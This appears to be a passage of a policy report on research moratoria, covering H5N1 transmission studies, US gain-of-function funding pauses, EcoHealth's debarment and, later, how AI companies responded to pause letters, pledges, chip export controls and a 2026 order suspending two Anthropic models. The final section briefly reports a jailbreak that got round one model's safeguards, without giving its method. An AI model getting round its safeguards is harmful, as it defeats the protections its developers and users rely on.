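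Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, named the recombinant DNA moratorium as the only American precedent. Paul Berg had called for that moratorium after abandoning his own experiment, but Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments and written them up, so they gave up only the follow-up work.

The signatories later extended the pause so that governments could review safety and security conditions. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists whose governments and institutions had approved the work should resume it. By then, a Dutch advisory committee had found that the containment at Erasmus was still appropriate, and Canada had decided to require the highest level of containment.

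On 23 January 2013, a year after the pause began, 40 scientists declared it over. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Fouchier planned to restart, within weeks, the part of his work that NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had to wait, because the United States had not finished its new funding rules and Japan was still reviewing its policies.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The laboratories were not inspected, but few groups did this kind of work, and many of them depended on NIH money. A scientist who continued in secret would have had trouble publishing the results without revealing when the experiments took place.

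Kempner, Merz and Bosk had argued in 2011 that scientists use moratoria partly to keep outside regulators away, and some evidence supports that view of the flu pause. Much of the year went into defending the research. At the press briefing that ended the pause, Richard Webby, one of the signatories, said the biggest lesson was that scientists could do better at highlighting the benefits. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the ending "premature and irresponsible". He complained that nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, and that scientists and funders with a stake in the research had dominated the official meetings. The editors of *Nature* agreed that an independent assessment was still missing.

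The pause did not prevent regulation. While it lasted, the US government issued a policy on research with potential for misuse, drafted special funding rules for H5N1 and asked for comments on stricter security requirements for laboratories that handled it. In October 2014 it stopped funding some of this research. The signatories probably wanted to influence the rules rather than avoid having any, since in their closing letter they told scientists to resume only where their country had dealt with the safety issues. Ebright's complaint about who dominated the meetings would still apply.

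### Fouchier and the export licence

Dutch officials used export law against one of the papers, but American officials used it against neither. EU rules from 2009 required a licence to send listed "dual-use" technology out of the EU, including by email. The list covered dangerous bird flu viruses and detailed information on how to develop or produce them. According to Arms Control Law, many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright but lacked the legal power, and export control was their only tool. Enemark says no European government had previously required a licence to submit a manuscript to a journal.

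On 17 April 2012 *Nature* reported that Fouchier would send *Science* his revised manuscript without a licence, after an expert meeting that the Dutch government had called for 23 April. He argued that American free-speech law would prevent the government from stopping *Science* once the journal had the paper. He also said that he did "not want to create a precedent" and might end up in court. A ministry spokeswoman replied that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of €78,000, about $102,000.

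Two days later three ministers told parliament in a letter that Fouchier needed a licence both for this paper and for another he had written with Kawaoka and Derek Smith of Cambridge University. In the letter, published as part of the Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), they denied press reports that they had already made a decision. On 20 April NIH accepted its board's advice to publish.

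Thirty experts discussed the paper in private in The Hague on 23 April. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest the next day, and Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, granted it on 27 April. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) quotes Bleker's announcement, in which he cited the experts' views and the American decision. *Science* published the paper in June, about a month after Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature*.

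Within a week, Fouchier had gone from announcing that he would defy the licence requirement to complying under protest. The American decision had made a refusal unlikely, so applying would probably delay him by only a few days, while submitting without a licence would expose him to prosecution. The licence also gave less protection than it seemed to, because the methods had already left the EU. The first version of the manuscript had gone to *Science* the previous year, and the American board had read both versions. Charatsis suggests that the requirement really served to delay worldwide release while the government weighed the risks.

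### Whether the paper was basic research

After the government rejected a formal objection in December 2012, the Erasmus Medical Centre sued on principle. The EU rules exempted information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". If either exemption covered the paper, Fouchier had not needed a licence.

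His side argued that the study was meant to show how flu viruses become transmissible between mammals, and that it used methods already published. The government replied that even if the overall aim was general, the individual experiments had practical objectives, and that known methods could still lead to new results.

The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. The judges held that making H5N1 transmissible through the air was a practical goal. They also found that Fouchier's choices had produced something new, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as confirmation. Because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the judges interpreted the exemptions narrowly and said that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. They accepted that licensing might delay publication but gave security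 priority. They dismissed as hypothetical the objection that no other EU country would have required a licence. Fouchier said he was "stunned", according to Dutch News' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013).

The court's test could cover much basic science, because almost every experiment has a practical objective in the narrow sense that the scientist is trying to make something happen, even if only to learn from it. But Fouchier had weakened his case by calling the study basic research while promoting its value for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Enemark notes that a scientist might call a project "applied" to win public money and "basic" to escape export controls.

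American rules exempt "fundamental research", which can include applied work, provided that scientists would ordinarily publish the results and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on doing so. Charatsis concludes that both H5N1 papers met this test. By contrast, to be exempt under the European rules, scientists have to show that their research has no specific practical aim.

The European Society for Virology protested to the president of the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law. The society estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. Fouchier planned to work on H7N9, a newer bird flu virus. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that he thought the ruling did not affect this work, because H7N9 was not on the list.

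### The appeal and the later guidance

Fouchier's side appealed. In a decision published in July 2015, the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the paper was basic research. The judges reasoned that Fouchier no longer had a legal interest in the case, because he had received the licence he asked for, without conditions, and had lost only legal fees. They concluded that the government should not have considered his objection and the lower court should not have heard the case.

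Fouchier gave up his chance of a ruling on the principle when he applied for the licence. Daniel Bernstein, who never applied for a licence for his encryption code, did get rulings on the substance. Van der Bruggen thought a Dutch scientist who wanted a ruling would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one. Few scientists would want to hold back a paper for years to do that. He also said the common opinion in the Netherlands was that the old rules still applied and scientists needed a licence. The Dutch government believed the litigation had vindicated its approach.

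The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult about the risks of misuse. The government declined in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise. The academy replied that this left "the same uncertainty as before", according to Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research*.

The EU replaced its export regulation in 2021 but kept the definition of basic scientific research. To help universities apply the regulation, the European Commission issued the non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which asks researchers to check papers and data sets against the control list before releasing them, even when a funder requires open access. Usually only a few passages of a paper contain controlled technology, and only those need a licence. Planning to publish controlled technology does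 not put it in the public domain, so releasing it without a licence could itself break the law.

The Commission suggests judging whether research is basic with a nine-level scale, first developed by NASA, that measures how close a technology is to practical use. Results from the first two levels generally count as basic research, those from levels three and four need case-by-case assessment, and anything higher does not qualify. Industry funding is another sign that research may not be basic, but neither test is decisive. The scale suits virology less well than spacecraft parts, because a study can be far from any product and still explain how to make a dangerous pathogen.

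In one of the Commission's examples, which resembles Fouchier's situation, a researcher wants to publish an article containing controlled technology in an American journal. A general licence covers exports of that technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because the journal will make the article available worldwide. The Commission advises asking the national authority whether to change or omit the controlled passages, restrict access to them or apply for an individual licence. American officials and journal editors had found omission and restricted access very difficult in 2012.

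Researchers still have to assess their own work under these rules, and universities vary widely in their experience of doing so. Héau (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that export controls remain difficult to apply to universities and research institutes. She urges governments to make academics more aware of the rules and to strengthen controls on technology that leaves the country as information rather than goods.

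## US funding pauses on gain-of-function research, 2014–2026

Less than two years after the flu researchers ended their voluntary pause, the US government imposed a compulsory one. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) traces the government's pause to safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reports that officials also found undeclared pathogens in insecure laboratories, and found that unprotected workers may have come into contact with pathogens. Some of the breaches happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates biosecurity at certain other laboratories.

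The accidents weakened the case for the ferret experiments, although the two were unrelated. Flu researchers had argued that their work was safe because they had taken every necessary precaution. Now the CDC's director conceded that people who regularly handle pathogens might grow careless.

### The 2014 pause

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new funding for certain work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Scientists could still test natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

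Whether the pause covered an experiment depended on its likely result, regardless of what the scientist was trying to learn. But in a briefing for Congress a month later, Shea described the pause as covering projects intended to enhance a virus. Under that reading, a scientist who only wanted to know where a virus came from could have continued, even if the experiment was likely to create a more dangerous virus.

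Like the restrictions on stem cell research, the pause was a condition of federal funding. The government encouraged scientists who had private money or had already received their federal money to pause voluntarily, but it is unclear how many did. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) told applicants that they could still propose the restricted experiments and that reviewers would not mark them down for it. NIH staff would then decide whether the pause applied and might steer the project towards experiments the pause did not cover.

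The pause stopped few projects. Most of the affected grants came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), Fauci's institute within NIH. Shea reports that NIAID wrote to at least 14 institutions holding 18 grants or contracts. It had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) also counts 18 projects and adds that 7 later received exemptions. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH director Francis Collins told The New York Times the pause had affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions. The counts may differ because they describe different dates. By these counts, officials exempted roughly two fifths to half of the projects they had stopped.

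The large number of exemptions could mean that the pause initially covered research it should not have. Scientists had warned that a poorly defined ban might even cover altering seasonal flu viruses to make vaccines. A critic of the research could equally conclude that the agencies funding it were too willing to let it continue. The totals do not show why each project restarted, so they are not enough to decide between these explanations.

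Officials expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three years. Some scientists lost work in the meantime. When the pause ended, Yoshihiro Kawaoka said his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold condition

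EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from animals to people, kept its project going by arguing that the pause did not cover it. In May 2014, NIAID had awarded it a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a partner. As the main recipient, EcoHealth was also accountable to NIH for the Wuhan institute's work.

On 28 May 2016, NIAID (2016) wrote that, based on EcoHealth's latest progress report, the grant might include research covered by the pause. It was concerned about the part of the project that tested predictions about how coronaviruses move between species. The next year's funding was due on 1 June, and NIAID would not release it until the question was resolved.

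NIAID then asked the grantee, EcoHealth, to determine within 15 days whether its own work fell under the pause. For each hybrid virus it planned to make, EcoHealth had to explain whether anyone could reasonably expect the virus to be more harmful or more transmissible than the natural MERS virus. If EcoHealth decided that the pause applied, it would have to redesign the work or drop it and accept a smaller budget. If it decided otherwise and NIAID agreed, the project could continue as planned.

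EcoHealth replied on 8 June that it wanted to understand how MERS might have originated in bats, and that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It proposed to stop, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next if a hybrid grew faster than certain benchmarks or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. This account comes from the *Action Referral Memorandum* in which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, later justified its penalty against EcoHealth.

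NIAID accepted the argument and told EcoHealth on 7 July that the pause did not apply, but it set a condition based on EcoHealth's offer. If any of the hybrids grew more than one log (ten times) better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with that virus and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The condition replaced a prediction with a measurement, although NIAID would learn the result only if EcoHealth reported it.

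NIAID wrote the condition into the grant in November 2016, left it out by mistake in May 2017, and restored it in June 2018 with different wording. The new version compared the hybrids with "wild type strains" instead of the parent strain. EcoHealth now had to notify NIAID immediately, and further research on the virus might need a departmental review, but the condition no longer explicitly required EcoHealth to stop.

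### The late report and the debarment

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due on 30 September 2019 but arrived on 3 August 2021. NIH staff found that an experiment it described had possibly exceeded the tenfold limit, and nobody had notified them. NIH also noted substantially higher mortality with some of the hybrids.

In October 2021, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, responded that EcoHealth had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018, and that NIH had therefore known about it for years. He also said that the fifth-year report was late because NIH's online system had locked EcoHealth out.

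NIH's experts compared the two reports and concluded that they more likely than not described different experiments. To check, NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have them. It forwarded the request to Wuhan and received nothing, and Daszak later told a House committee that the grant did not require EcoHealth to hold such records. NIH's computer logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In an October 2021 email, Daszak had given another explanation for the missing report, writing that once NIH renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file it.

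The House committee's Republican majority and Democratic minority both rejected the lockout claim, though they disagreed about much else. The Democrats thought the growth described in both annual reports had arguably exceeded the limit. The Republicans pointed out that, even if the experiment was the same, mentioning it in an annual report did not satisfy a rule requiring immediate notice.

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and debarred it from federal grants and contracts for five years in January 2025. By then, EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised to do no more research on recombinant viruses. The official in charge decided these changes had come too late to be convincing. HHS had already debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years after it failed to contest the action.

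HHS punished EcoHealth for late paperwork, missing records, inaccurate explanations and a failure to report, not for breaking the pause. NIH told the House committee that the project met neither the 2014 definition nor the one that replaced it, although critics argue that both should have covered it.

Much of this disagreement comes from the 2014 wording, which referred to "enhanced" viruses without saying what to compare them with. In its May 2016 letter, NIAID asked for a comparison with the natural viruses that cause SARS and MERS. A hybrid could grow ten times better than its parent bat virus and still be less dangerous than either of those. NIAID could therefore say that EcoHealth was doing no restricted research and still want to hear about tenfold growth, while a critic who compares the hybrid with its parent will see an enhanced virus. NIH's reading is defensible, but the public announcement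 had not specified it, and NIAID applied it by asking EcoHealth, which stood to lose the funding.

EcoHealth's June 2016 reply was an example of reclassification, because EcoHealth made its argument openly to its funder, NIH, which agreed. Its later conduct is harder to classify. Its false claim that it was locked out suggests concealment, while Daszak's email suggests that EcoHealth neglected the report. NIH was also lax. The earliest reminder HHS describes about the missing report is from June 2021, and in 2023 the department's inspector general found that NIH and EcoHealth had both failed to monitor the work effectively.

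### The 2017 framework and the 2024 policy

The White House issued guidance in January 2017 on how agencies should review this kind of research. HHS adopted a review framework on 19 December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day. HHS was the only department to set up such a process, and the only one that had reported funding gain-of-function research.

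The framework applied to projects that reviewers could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of pathogens with pandemic potential. A panel from across the department was supposed to weigh the risks and benefits before NIH funded one. Few projects reached the panel, because NIH first had to decide that a proposal met the definition. When EcoHealth applied to renew its grant in November 2018, for example, NIAID decided that the framework did not cover the proposed work on more distantly related animal viruses. It approved the renewal and dropped the tenfold condition.

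In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a replacement policy, due to take effect a year later. It would have covered any experiment that produced a dangerous enough pathogen, whatever the starting virus, making it harder to argue that a project was exempt because it began with an obscure bat virus. It would also have required extra review for all research on pathogens and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous.

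In September 2024, a Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill to transfer NIH's authority over gain-of-function funding to an independent panel, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in both chambers in 2025.

### Executive Order 14292

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the Biden policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had written a new policy. It applied to infectious agents and toxins in general, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three groups of viruses. It also listed outcomes that could make an experiment dangerous, such as resistance to a useful treatment.

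NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 7 May, withdrew the agency's plans for the Biden policy and announced that NIH would stop accepting applications for the newly restricted work. On 18 June, NIH (2025) said it would end support for such research in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for it elsewhere. It gave all grantees until 30 June to check their projects for work that met the definition.

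By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 for tuberculosis research, 12 of which fell under the clause on resistance to treatment. The group says most of the suspended tuberculosis studies were looking for genes that help the bacterium survive drugs or evade the immune system. The bacterium can already do both, and scientists have to study how it does so to develop better treatments. In a letter, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

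The Washington Post found that Memoli had also overruled NIH's own reviewers by adding nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they considered safe. NIH did not deny this. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said that NIAID staff had identified the projects that might meet the definition and then "inappropriately" decided which ones did. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list, with final decisions to be made under the new policy.

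In 2016 NIAID let the grantee judge first whether the funding pause covered its work, whereas in 2025 NIH's leaders would not accept that judgement even from the agency's own scientists. Their refusal made it less likely that a dangerous project would escape notice, but it also stopped work that specialists had already examined and cleared.

On 29 July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) publicly objected to the suspensions on behalf of 40 organisations, including scientific societies, patient groups and research institutes. It told NIH's director that the suspensions had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, and warned that they could drive scientists out of the field. The signatories had an interest in restoring the money, but NIH confirmed in its own statement that it had suspended projects before anyone had decided whether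 they were dangerous, which supports their main complaint.

Some scientists who favoured tighter control were also uneasy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for more oversight of gain-of-function research, gave the order cautious support. Other experts said its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

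### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it to grantees on 28 July in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In *Fauci hearing fact-check*, Gounder (2026) counts it as the sixth rewriting of the disputed definition in thirteen years.

The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These are making a pathogen more harmful, weakening immunity or a vaccine against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it hardier or easier to transmit, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The prohibition applies only if the outcome could also cause serious harm to society, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the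 health system. Without this condition, a great deal of routine microbiology would be ineligible for funding.

Purely computational research stays eligible for federal funding unless it involves a country or institution that the government has listed as a concern. The policy also bars federal funding for any life sciences research in those countries, no matter how safe the experiment is.

A larger category below the prohibited one covers research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes. A federal agency can fund such a project only after a new review body outside the agency has examined it. The body will serve the whole government, and its members will include specialists in biology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. They must have no conflict of interest, and the government must publish their names. Reviews should normally take no more than 90 days,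 or 30 in urgent cases. The reviewers can only recommend whether an agency should fund a project, whereas the board in the bill before Congress would vote on whether it may.

This arrangement addresses one weakness of the 2017 framework, because a funding agency can no longer clear a borderline project by itself. Applicants still make the first judgement, but the agency must check it and send all their answers, including negative ones, to the review body.

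The word "achieves" in the 2026 definition would have mattered in EcoHealth's case, because the 2014 test covered only results that people could expect beforehand. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth had a similar duty after July 2016, but only as a condition of one grant. The new duty applies to all federally funded life sciences research, but the policy has no threshold as clear as a tenfold limit for when it begins.

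The penalties have also changed applicants' incentives. Grantees who break the rules risk losing current grants and future eligibility, and they must agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtain it by deception. Scientists can also lose funding for failing to recognise a dangerous result. In 2016 EcoHealth had a financial reason to say that the rule did not apply. Scientists now have reason to say that it might, or to choose a different experiment, because wrongly saying that it doesn't apply could end their careers, which is worse than the paperwork and months of delay that follow if they wrongly say it does.

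### Evidence of overcompliance

Several scientists expect the policy to discourage research that it does not prohibit. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Lipsitch told Reardon that officials could apply it in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology says the categories are broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training.

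These are predictions. The firmest evidence that restrictions have stopped harmless work comes from the tuberculosis suspensions of 2025. The excess caution in that case came from NIH, whose leaders chose to stop every project on the list rather than risk breaching the president's order. The exemptions granted during the 2014 pause may also be evidence that restrictions stopped harmless work.

There is less evidence about scientists' own choices. Microbiologists may be rewording applications or dropping studies, as some researchers in Kempner's survey did, but it would take a similar survey to find out.

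### What remains unimplemented

Under the policy, the projects that NIH had stopped remain suspended until funding agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for the guidance to institutions. Neither appears to have been announced by early December. Universities and other institutions with federal life sciences funding have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees and train their researchers.

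NIH cannot process borderline projects under the new rules. Scientists whose grants it suspended in the summer of 2025 have waited well over a year for a decision on whether their work was dangerous.

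## How AI companies and researchers have responded to restrictions, 2023–2026

Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a funding condition like the one that froze the tuberculosis grants would hardly affect it. Since 2023 campaigners and governments have used open letters, voluntary pledges and export controls instead. None of these made it illegal for an American company to train a more capable model. The strictest limited who could buy advanced chips or use a finished model. Outsiders can see some of the responses, such as a company withdrawing a product, but they mostly depend on what the companies choose to publish to learn what happens inside the laboratories.

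### The 2023 request for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute said that the pause would cover only the largest training runs and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent.

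The laboratories did not pause. About six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead". Google had announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He did not say this was in response to the request, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, launched a rival developer, xAI, that July.

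In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. By then it had more than 30,000 signatures. He thought executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", which fits the behaviour of Elon Musk, who signed the letter and founded the AI company xAI the same year. The letter also offered no way to check whether a competitor had stopped. And the institute had no such training of its own to pause, unlike Paul Berg, whose 1974 call for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments applied to his own research.

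Axios thought the campaigners might still be succeeding in the long run, because the letter made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. A year after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute complained that even safety-minded companies experimented until the results were "manifestly dangerous" and only then considered a pause.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, mark AI-generated sound and images, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

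The pledges had no penalties and no monitoring. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model that the pledges didn't cover. The September version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

The most detailed check on whether companies kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the pledges, and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

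The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 and Google with 76.7, while Apple scored lowest with 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

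The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports add up to about 17.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that a company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke the promise, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights.

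Other scoring choices made companies look better. Firms that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The scores therefore measure documentation more than conduct, and any one company's score could be too high or too low.

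The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. They also describe a 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article for which a journalist asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. The journalist found evidence of more testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence that companies were sharing information or letting outsiders report faults.

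The pledges companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen companies signed at first, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, defining when a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

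By March 2025 the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with a published policy, so roughly two in five signatories had missed the deadline. The promise to stop is much harder to check than the promise to publish, because each company sets its own threshold and usually runs the tests itself.

### The European code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to accompany the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. The code is for providers of general-purpose AI models and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act.

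Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected signing the EU code of practice to bring less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not among them.

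Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The code bound only companies that signed it, so Meta's refusal was not defiance in the sense used here. Meta still had to obey the act, but it gave up the easiest way to prove that it did.

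xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Google signed the whole code while warning that parts of the act could have unintended consequences. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records both objections. These are mild forms of compliance under protest. The Commission's list documents who signed, but says nothing about whether they have done what the code asks.

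### Chips for China

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules apply to suppliers, so Chinese developers could not choose whether to accept them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the first rules restricted chips based on both how fast they compute and how fast they exchange data with other chips.

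Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, designed versions for China that fell just below the US export limits. For the A800, it cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Software companies had done much the same with 40-bit encryption in the 1990s. The slower chips were still good enough to train strong models, so the Commerce Department changed the criteria in October 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which had much less computing power. The government restricted it in April 2025 and agreed a few months later to license it in return for a share of the revenue.

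DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer to have worked with reduced chips. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, another of these chips. According to the V3 technical report, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's engineers used a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, stored many numbers at lower precision, and scheduled traffic between chips to make up for the slow links.

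DeepSeek's V3 mainly shows what developers could do under the first, looser version of the export controls, because it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Many people nevertheless took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This was an unusually direct admission that the controls were hurting, and he had nothing obvious to gain by making it.

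Chinese companies also stockpiled chips. In August 2023, before the rules tightened, the *Financial Times* reported that four of the largest had ordered $5 billion worth from Nvidia. Others rented computing power in data centres outside China, a form of relocation.

Some buyers and sellers broke the law. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to taking part in a smuggling scheme. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said that workers in the wider scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Nobody can tell from such cases how many chips reached China undetected.

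Nvidia argues against tighter export controls on the grounds that the existing ones backfired. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them "a failure", saying that they had cost the company much of its Chinese market and spurred local competitors. Nvidia has a financial interest in looser rules, but Chinese chipmakers did gain customers when American chips became scarce.

### The order against Anthropic, June 2026

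Until 2026 American export controls on AI mainly affected hardware. In June the government used them on two finished models.

Officials had already been moving towards earlier access to AI models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access.

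A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The logic is the same as in the "deemed export" rules on talking to foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

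Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it went further than the order required and switched both models off for everyone. This is the best-documented case of compliance in AI, because every customer could see that the models were gone.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent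 process.

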